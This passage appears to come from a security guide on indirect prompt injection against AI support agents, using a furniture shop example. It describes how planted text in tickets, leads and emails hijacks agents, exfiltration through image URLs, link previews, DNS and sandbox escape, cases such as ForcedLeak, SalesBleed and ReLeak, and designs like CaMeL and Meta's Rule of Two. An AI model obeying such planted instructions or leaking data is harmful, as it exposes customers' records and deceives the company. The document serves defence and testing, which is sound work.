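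Real attempts are not independent, partly because successes cluster in certain settings. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a screen without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, an attacker would have had a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts, but the rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

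In Anthropic's September results, successful attacks were also concentrated in a few scenarios. Shade's first version succeeded in about 24 of its 8,000 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on. Those successes fell in only seven of the 40 scenarios, whereas about 18 scenarios would have had at least one if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

Attackers also learn what works and reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models came faster partway through the competition, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and kept using it. When the team replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One participant's family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

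The 63% can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and finding a weak field matters more to the shop than knowing the average. An agent with no weak field might withstand thousands of attempts. But if an agent handles 12 fields safely and obeys instructions in the thirteenth, the fifth attempt might succeed, and anyone who copies the text could then repeat the attack.

Willison (2025) considers resisting 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security. He objects to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI developers to think like Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in extra strength. Willison agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but rejects them as an approach to security. Unlike the bridge builders, developers face attackers who search for weak points.

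Willison's objection is strongest where a single successful attack would be a disaster, as with an agent that can open every customer's record. It is weaker where other software limits the loss. If the agent can refund at most $40 per ticket and obeys 0.5% of hostile tickets, an attacker has to send an average of 200 tickets to get each refund. The shop can tolerate that rate for refunds, and it has a good chance of noticing the tickets. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Test attackers like Shade don't have to avoid detection, which is one reason their success rates are high.

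### Testing the shop's own agent

Published rates can help a company choose between models, but they don't cover its own prompt, tools and fields. A test of those should start with the inventory of customer-writable fields. The furniture shop has 13, counting the agent's own notes. In a test copy of its systems filled with invented customers, the shop puts a harmless marker instruction in each field, asking for something pointless and easy to detect, such as adding a made-up word to an internal note. Each field gets its own word, as in the inventory.

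The tester should check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's reply, because a hijacked agent can give a normal reply. Gray Swan's judging software checked which actions the agent had taken. A simple program can do this more reliably than another model. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can also be fooled.

If the agent obeys a marker, text in that field can steer it, but it might still refuse a dangerous request. A second round should therefore test an action that the shop forbids, such as opening the record of a decoy customer unrelated to the ticket. The decoy's details are invented, so a successful attack doesn't expose any real customer's data.

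Each test needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same text. An attack that works half the time will escape a single run half the time, but it will escape five runs only about 3% of the time. Rarer failures need far more:

| Clean runs per field | Runs for 13 fields | 95% upper bound for each field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 45% |
| 25 | 325 | 11% |
| 300 | 3,900 | 1% |

If a run costs five cents, the largest version costs $195, much less than one leaked customer list could cost. But the bounds apply only to the wording tested. Even three hundred runs of one sentence reveal almost nothing about how the model would handle a different one, and an attacker will use different wording. Nasr and colleagues advise defenders to try to break their own systems by hand and to tell outside testers exactly how the defences work. The shop could ask a tester who knows its prompt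 and detectors to spend a few days on the fields that looked weakest.

The shop should also run several hundred ordinary tickets through the same setup, because a model that refuses every refund request will score very well on a test of only hostile tickets.

Test results hold only for the system as tested, and Anthropic's card gives two examples of how easily that system can change. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs as done without extended reasoning, but a new default in Anthropic's software had switched it on, so the published figures were for runs with extended reasoning. In browser tests of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had been passed to an older model. A company whose requests are diverted this way could test one model and unknowingly deploy two. It should record which model answered each ticket and ask its vendor how requests get diverted.

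A newer or larger model may also be worse at resisting instructions in customer text. With extended reasoning on, attacks by the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19.47% against the smaller Sonnet 5. Models change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. The shop should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a detector, and keep the old model available until the new one has passed.

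Public testing is also moving toward whole systems. Reflection is helping to fund a three-week Gray Swan bounty for indirect injections against agents as companies deploy them, with their surrounding software. Earlier rounds mostly tested models in simulated tasks. A useful test for the shop is also whether an attacker can get anything out of the whole system with a hostile ticket. Some designers go further and assume that the model will sometimes fail.

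### What criminals have done so far

Most of the public evidence on indirect injection comes from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read that user's email, because the program didn't check whether a click came from a person. The remedy, as at Meta, is an ordinary check in code.

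There is less evidence of criminal use. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. That is evidence of intent and investment, but not of actual thefts. The Instagram takeovers did real harm through an AI support agent, but the attackers made their requests to it directly and probably benefited from a missing check. The attacks on Supabase and Atlassian users were demonstrations.

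The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. If an agent leaks a record and then sends the customer an ordinary reply, there is little for anyone to notice, and a company that doesn't store what its agent read can't reconstruct the attack later. Criminals may also have had easier options, such as the stolen passwords used to get into Okta's and Twitter's support tools.

The history of blind XSS suggests that years can pass between the demonstration of an attack and the discovery that someone has used it. Baldwin demonstrated his toolkit in 2012, and the thefts from Magento shops through their helpdesks came to light in 2017. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. If a shop keeps a year of its agent's tool calls, along with the text the agent read before each one, it can search them when someone publishes a new technique to see whether anyone had already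 tried it.

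## Closing the routes by which data can leave

If a hostile ticket gets past the model's training and the furniture shop's detector, the agent may look up another customer's address. The attacker gets the address only if it leaves the company. Giving the agent no tool for sending emails or files isn't enough to prevent that, because other programs act on what the agent writes.

### Leaks without a "send" tool

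Images are the best-known route. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. The rest of the address can hold almost any text, and the server's owner can read it. If a hijacked agent includes an image in its answer and puts a customer's details in the image's address, the employee's browser sends those details to the server as soon as the answer appears. The employee may notice only a broken image.

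Chat programs can also leak data through links. When a link appears in a Slack message, Slack fetches the page to build a preview, so data can leave even if nobody clicks the link. Security researchers call an attack that needs no click from the victim "zero-click".

Before a computer can contact a server, it has to use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to turn the server's name into a numeric address. The query usually ends up at a DNS server chosen by the domain's owner. If the name contains stolen data, the owner can read it there, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. A name can be about 250 characters long, enough for one person's name, street address and email address.

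An attacker who can read the agent's replies doesn't need any of this. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent put the data in a reply on the attacker's own support ticket.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces the image route to the researcher Johann Rehberger's demonstration against a Bing agent on June 18, 2023. Salesforce has since repaired its agent product several times because of similar leaks.

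### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a "lead", or possible customer. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, about the lead. Anyone who fills in the form can therefore write text that may be read by an agent with access to sales records.

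The security company Noma showed that instructions planted in a sales lead could make Salesforce's Agentforce collect other leads' email addresses and send them out in an image URL. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives it a severity score of 9.4, and Willison's *ForcedLeak* calls it a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug".

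Salesforce already had a defence against this, a content security policy that listed the servers from which the browser could load content for its pages. But one domain on the list had expired, so an outsider could register it and receive whatever the browser sent there. The browser enforced the list correctly, but the list had become unsafe because of a change elsewhere, as the compiler at Tymshare had.

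According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce deployed its main fix on September 8. Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" on its agents' output. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the services behind Agentforce would apply the list, so the company no longer relied on the employee's browser to block an untrusted address.

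Neither repair made the agent less likely to obey instructions planted in a lead. Salesforce acknowledged this in a statement to Hackread (*ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*), calling prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual submissions, since text planted before the fix would still be in their records. ForcedLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and no real theft through it is publicly known.

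### More leaks through forms

Seven months after that fix, another security company, Capsule Security, reported leaks in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the hostile text entered through public lead forms and forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, and could make an agent send data to an attacker's server. Both vendors released patches.

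The AI-generated summary of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule had discovered. No theft is publicly known in this case either, though the entry's headline could suggest that criminals had used these flaws.

Zenity then found an attack that bypassed the Trusted URLs list. It named the attack SalesBleed and reported it to Salesforce on June 1, 2026. The hostile text again came in through Web-to-Lead and stayed in the CRM until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. According to a report in Russian, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the software that checked addresses misread certain domain endings and sequences of characters, so it let through addresses that weren't on the list.

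Published accounts differ on how the data left. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it left through DNS. Antipov describes an image loaded by the employee's browser and a link preview fetched by Slack. Both can be right, because a browser or Slack has to look up a server's name through DNS before it requests anything from that server. A tool that inspects only web requests can therefore miss data that has already left in the lookup.

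The agent's permissions made the leak worse. The form collected sales enquiries, but in Zenity's tests the agent could also open the table of existing accounts (三村, 2026, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*). Zenity had the agent send out company names and deal sizes, and said an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

Antipov adds that Agentforce could show the employee a message saying it had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. This false reassurance is worse than no message, because the employee has no reason to report the lead. The lead also stayed in the CRM, where it could hijack the agent again when someone next asked about it.

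Zenity found a related problem with the agent's ability to reply in Slack. An outsider who hijacked the agent could make it post a phishing message in a work discussion without anyone's approval. The message would appear under the name of a tool employees trusted, and it wouldn't make clear who had prompted it.

Salesforce fixed the address check on August 18, 11 weeks after Zenity's report. By September 21, Zenity had confirmed repairs to the whole chain, including a default rule that a user must approve such Slack posts. Zenity published its findings three days later. 三村 reports that public sources show no real-world abuse of SalesBleed.

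### Microsoft's agents

In 2025, Zenity's researchers built a copy of a consulting firm's customer-service agent in Copilot Studio and got it to email out customer records. This agent could send messages because its job was to answer customers. The records were demonstration data, so no customers were affected.

Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Zenity's researchers, writing on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, infer from their tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their hostile text before it reached the agent. Salesforce had tried to stop data from leaving, whereas this fix screened incoming text, which an attacker can reword and submit again.

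Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In June 2025, a team then called Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot leak data. A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack devised by the security company Varonis that could steal emails, login codes and private files after one click.

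The EchoLeak team now works for Cato Networks, whose researchers also carried out the Atlassian demonstration. On December 3, 2026, the team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). An employee didn't need to open the hostile email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) explains the three routes by which data could leave.

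In one attack, the employee's browser loaded an image through Microsoft's Bing search service, which passed the data to an outside server. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's servers leaked the data while processing the file in the background. The leak happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The last attack broke out of the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave that environment.

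Microsoft received the reports between July 29 and August 20 and had fixed all three flaws by November 15. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

### Comparing the restrictions

A company can restrict these exits in several ways:

| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text output | Images and clickable links in the console | Other programs that turn addresses into links | No pictures, and more copying by hand |
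| Allowed-address list with ownership checks | Requests to unknown servers | Mistakes in the check, and allowed servers that pass data on | Regular review |
| No automatic fetching | Leaks that need no click | Links that an employee clicks | No previews |
| Fixed reply recipient | Replies to a stranger | Replies to an attacker who is the customer | Employees handle requests to write to someone else |
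| Network-level blocking | Connections and name lookups from the agent's servers | Employees' browsers and other companies' servers | Set-up, and faults when a supplier changes its addresses |

Plain-text output is the easiest of these to implement in a tool that a company builds itself. The console encodes whatever the agent writes, so the browser displays any image markup as text instead of loading the image. This is the old remedy for cross-site scripting (XSS), and it works here because a browser interprets the output.

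Copying addresses by hand would take the furniture shop's employees less than three hours a month if they needed to open a link in 1,000 of their 10,000 monthly tickets and each copy took ten seconds. The shop can avoid even this work by having the console's own code create the links. The agent supplies an order number, and the console checks that the order exists and links to its page. Product photos can work the same way, with the agent supplying a product number and the console showing the photo from the shop's server. Because the agent never writes an address in either case, an attacker can't use a ticket to choose one.

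Plain text doesn't help if the agent's answer then goes to a program that handles text differently. Slack, for instance, can turn a bare web address into a link and fetch a preview. The shop should therefore turn off previews for the agent's messages or remove web addresses from them.

An allowed-address list is more useful when the agent has to show material from several places, but someone has to maintain it. ForcedLeak shows why each domain on the list needs a named owner and a renewal date. If the shop allows 30 domains and an employee spends ten minutes on each every quarter, the reviews take 20 hours a year. Cutting the list to five domains would reduce that to less than four hours. A program can also check daily for domains that are about to expire.

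Ownership checks wouldn't have stopped the leak through Bing, because Microsoft owned Bing the whole time. Bing was unsafe because it would fetch an outside address on request. A list of allowed destinations should therefore exclude any service that forwards requests or lets strangers see what arrives, whoever owns it. SalesBleed also suggests that the checking software should reject odd addresses instead of trying to interpret them. This would occasionally block a legitimate address with unusual characters, which an employee could then open by hand.

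Turning off automatic fetching mostly means that an attacker needs an employee to click a link. Some employees will, and SearchLeak needed only one click. The change still helps, because an employee may hesitate over a strange link but has no chance to stop an image that loads by itself.

If the agent can reply only to the customer's address on file, it can't send a reply to an address it found in a message. When an innocent customer forwards a hostile email to the shop, the reply goes to that customer and not to the email's author. But if the attacker opened the ticket from their own account, the reply goes to the attacker. The same problem arises in Zenity's Copilot Studio demonstration, because a customer-service agent has to answer the people who write to it.

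Network-level blocking covers programs that the agent runs on the company's side. The shop's agent may need to reach only the shop's database, its ticketing system, a courier and the company that supplies the model. The shop can block all other connections, and it can set its DNS server to refuse lookups of any other name, since data can also leave through DNS. This takes an engineer perhaps a few days to set up, and the agent will stop working now and then when the courier moves to a new server.

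These rules don't apply to an employee's browser at home or to Slack's or Microsoft's servers. A company that rents its agent from a vendor may not control the agent's network. It has to ask the vendor which systems fetch addresses from the agent's output, including any that run after the conversation ends.

### Looking for exits from the receiving end

The shop can test for routes by which data can leave, much as Baldwin's toolkit tested for hidden readers. It registers a domain only for this test and logs every web request and name lookup the domain receives. In the test copy of its systems, it puts a different harmless address on that domain in each place the agent's output can appear, such as the console, an internal note, a Slack channel and a generated return form. If anything contacts the domain, the address shows which output caused it.

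This test doesn't require the tester to hijack the model, so it can find an open route out for data even if the model refuses every hostile ticket. It also doesn't rely on on-screen messages. A tester who trusted Agentforce's notice about blocked content would have passed a system that was leaking data.

The test should continue after the agent has answered. ReLeak's background files leaked up to eight minutes later, and a report that an employee opens once a month could take weeks to leak. The shop should leave the test material in place for at least a month and repeat the test when it adds a feature that displays, converts or forwards the agent's output.

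The tester should attempt both a connection and a name lookup from inside the isolated environments where agents run code. This would be a fair check on a vendor's promise of no network traffic. However, ReLeak describes an escape that took more effort than this, so data may still be able to leave by a less obvious route even if both attempts fail.

To investigate a theft of data, the shop also needs records of browser traffic and DNS queries. The evidence that data left may appear only there, while the agent's log shows an ordinary answer with a picture in it.

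### Is the way out the easiest part to remove?

The route by which data can leave often looks like the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. A support agent has to read customers' messages and needs some private data to answer them, but it seldom needs to load a picture from a stranger's server. A block on outgoing requests is also easy to check, as is a database rule.

The history of these products seems to count against this view. Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted addresses in September 2025, and within nine months Zenity had reported a way around it. Microsoft has had to close one route after another since 2025. Experienced engineers at both companies knew about the problem and still missed routes.

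ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and the leak through Bing all got past systems that tried to separate good addresses from bad ones. A console that displays only text needs no list of addresses that could go out of date and no address check that could be fooled. These cases are therefore better evidence against filtering a route than against removing it. The escape from Copilot's isolated environment is stronger evidence against removal, since Microsoft thought it had cut that environment off completely.

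Slack previews and background file processing are harder to deal with, because a company can't close a route it doesn't know about. Vendors have more routes to close than a company that builds its own console for a few tasks. Their customers want images, links and finished documents, and any of those features may make a request to an outside server. The company building its own console can leave most of them out. The public record also overstates how often attackers can get data out, because researchers rarely write about tools from which they couldn't extract anything.

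Obscure exits may not stay hidden for long, though. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to find the flaws in ReLeak. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, so a company shouldn't leave an exit open because it assumes nobody will look for it.

Closing these routes protects data but doesn't stop an agent from taking other harmful actions. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how researchers made an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Better control of the agent's output might have stopped the leak, but preventing the free booking would have required a limit on what the agent could charge.

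A support desk has to reply to customers, but it can make those replies much safer by matching the recipient to the records the agent can read. If the agent can read only the record of the customer who opened the ticket, and can reply only to the contact details on that record, a hijacked reply can't disclose another customer's data. It could still disclose the agent's instructions or an employee's private note on the ticket, so neither should contain anything the company wouldn't want that customer to read.

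## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A hijacked agent does damage because the model that reads the hostile ticket also controls the tools. A company can divide the work so that one model reads tickets but has no tools, and the software that uses the tools never takes instructions from a ticket. Hostile text can still make the reading model give a wrong answer, but that model can't look up a stranger's address or issue a refund.

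### A planner, a reader and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed an early version of this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His "privileged" model, the planner, takes instructions from the user and can call tools. His "quarantined" model, the reader, handles untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them.

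Suppose an employee asks such an assistant to summarise the latest ticket. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the ticket, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2 and notifies the planner only that VAR2 is ready, so the planner never sees what the customer wrote. The planner then instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the employee.

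The controller must never pass the reader's free text to the planner, because a hostile ticket can make the reader repeat the attack in its summary. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can verify. If the reader has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary agent and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets customer text through to the planner would undo the protection. The design also assumes the person giving instructions can be trusted. An employee who pastes a hostile ticket into a request gives the attacker's text directly to the planner.

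That assumption fails at a support desk where customers write to the agent, because the request itself is untrusted. The company therefore has to supply the instructions by deciding in advance how the software should handle each kind of ticket.

### Six patterns and a furniture retailer's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model. The team, which included researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, asked instead what useful agents people could build with narrower powers. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The team describes six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees:

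| Pattern | How it limits the model | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Spoil the answer for its own document |
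| Dual LLM | The planner handles stored text only by name | Change the text stored under that name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads outside data | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

The action selector is the strictest pattern. It works like a telephone menu that understands ordinary speech. A customer who asks about a password, for example, gets a link to the settings page. The model never reads the results of the actions it selects. The other patterns let the agent do more with outside text, but they also give an attacker more to influence.

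One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a furniture retailer's chatbot. It answers questions about prices and assembly, and can also file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. To keep the chatbot away from other customers' orders, they propose either asking for the customer's credentials when an action begins or restricting the whole session to that customer's data.

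They consider the retailer's own reference material fairly safe if it excludes product reviews, so they concentrate on what the customer types. A stranger might trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that sends the customer's data out through a link or an image. Someone else might get the bot to insult the company and then post a screenshot.

The team compares three designs. In the first, a classifier rejects messages that have nothing to do with furniture. But the classifier judges each message as a whole, so an attacker can attach a hostile request to a genuine question about sofas. In the second, an action selector compares each message with a list of requests that honest customers might make, and runs the one that matches. A hostile message can cause a false match, but every request on the list should be safe to run. However, the bot turns away honest requests that nobody thought to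 list.

The third design uses context minimisation. After the bot turns a question into a search, the software deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the search and its results. Any instruction in the message to put a hostile link in the answer is therefore no longer in the model's input.

These designs suit a bot that takes messages from one customer at a time. An agent in a support console may also read old tickets, delivery notes and forwarded emails, and the case study leaves out this kind of outside text, along with product reviews. The console agent needs a separate component to read such text, and some control over where that component's output goes.

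### CaMeL, step by step

Willison's design has a flaw he missed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner uses the reader to find the address, but hostile text in the notes makes the reader return the attacker's address instead. The document goes to the attacker, even though the planner never sees the hostile text and its plan is correct.

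Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison called the system the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop asks a CaMeL assistant to email an assembly guide to the address given in a ticket. The assistant would work like this:

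1. The planner sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the ticket, asks the reader for an email address, fetches the guide and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. When it fetches the ticket, it attaches labels to the text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
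3. The reader receives the ticket and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives the address the ticket's labels, because the address came from the ticket.
4. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call. The shop's policy might allow an address that matches the customer's record and ask the employee about any other.

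If hostile text has changed the address, the fourth step catches it, because the policy checks whether the address came from a ticket and whether the shop already trusts it. This check works even when the text isn't recognised as an attack.

The labels are called capabilities. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, information about authority travels with the item.

CaMeL limits what hostile text can do, but it doesn't make the model that reads the text any harder to fool. The text can still distort a summary or supply a false fact. It can also influence a choice already in the plan. If the program sends spare parts when a customer reports damage and a guide otherwise, a hostile ticket can determine which one is sent, but it can't add a third action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen, calls this branch steering. Its examples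 include fake buttons that lead an agent down a dangerous path already in its plan.

The interpreter can have faults too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that it can miss some indirect influences, so a value may keep a "trusted" label even though untrusted text helped determine it. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still finds such rules hard to think through.

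A policy that is checked only when a tool is called can also stop a job halfway. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If a plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL may do a long investigation before it refuses the last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before anything runs and, if it finds a violation, sends the plan back to the planner for repair. Because the check simplifies loops, it will sometimes reject safe plans.

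### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. In other tasks, the agent reads content with hostile instructions planted in it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the ordinary tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in a version of AgentDojo where one agent hands parts of each task to several others. They ran 949 attacks per model in each arrangement:

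| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

They set no policies, so these gains came entirely from fixing the plan before the agent read anything. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but this reflects the age of the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general resistance.

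The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited messages between agents. In a demonstration where every agent ran CaMeL, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The summary contained hostile text from the database, and the notification agent treated the whole message as instructions from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions.

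The team also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL to messages between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent can search again after seeing a result, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program treated it as if it were for the requested dates.

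*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a harsher trade-off. On a set of newly generated attacks, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. The difference in completed tasks is too large for the small sample to explain. A company that looked only at these results would reasonably choose PromptArmor.

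Attacks tailored to a defense, like those of Nasr and colleagues, get past most detectors. An attacker who adapts to CaMeL can more often fool the model that reads customer content, but still can't add a step to the plan.

#### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, estimated how often planning in advance is impossible. They sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether one sequence of actions would work whatever the data turned out to be. It wouldn't for 20 of them, made up of 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. An agent asked to pay whatever bill is in a file, for instance, can plan very little before reading the file.

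The Microsoft team built FIDES, a system that can handle some of these tasks. It labels data much as CaMeL does, but lets the planner see certain outputs from the reader. For example, the planner can have the reader check whether an email contains a meeting request, and the reader can return only yes or no. If it returns yes, the planner has the reader extract the details, then passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

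FIDES includes the form of an answer in its labels. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount. A policy can therefore allow a yes or no, but not free text, to influence an important action. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, though hostile text can still cause a wrong answer.

With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack that would have violated them. An ordinary agent without policies failed to stop 152. On tasks without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% across the four settings and FIDES completed 50%. When the ordinary agent had to follow the same policies, it completed 42%. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, and FIDES did better with the stronger reasoning model o1.

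*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that lets an agent read, act and read again, but reduces the agent's permissions when it reads something untrusted. The agent writes its actions as a program in Haskell. ELBA rejects any program that doesn't fit the permitted types of action, and makes further checks as the program runs. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did. With policies off, it completed about 15% more.

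Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the attackers' skill. All four of their models had already resisted every standard attack without any policies, so the team altered the software to give a reader any planted instruction it met as its task. Up to 42% of these forced attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed during the attacks from between 67% and 76% to between 40% and 48%.

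This is stronger evidence for separation than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. It also shows that agents complete fewer tasks under separation. A company whose agent can do little harm may prefer to complete more tasks and rely on a model that usually resists attacks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test for deciding when an agent needs this kind of protection. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

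- **A:** It can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- **B:** It can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** It can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty context must not work on its own. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads web pages (A) and knows the customer's private details (B), so it has to ask a person before it books anything and can't visit web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant that browses freely has A and C, so Meta would run it in a closed-off browser without the user's logins. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

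The third property in Meta's rule includes changing something, so the rule covers an agent that refunds the wrong person, which Willison's lethal trifecta does not. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* and called the rule the best practical advice then available.

He soon found a fault in it, which he described in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, a bot that answers product questions in public could post a phishing link under the shop's name. Meta could reply that some of these cases involve a "sensitive system" and so also have property B. But if every system that an agent could misuse counts as sensitive, A and C rarely occur without B, and the rule becomes much less simple.

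The rule also doesn't distinguish between amounts of access. An agent that can open one customer's record and an agent that can open 4 million both have property B. It is also unclear what starting a new session achieves if the agent keeps notes, because any hostile text it copies into a note will carry over to the next session.

Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or false statements in its replies, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

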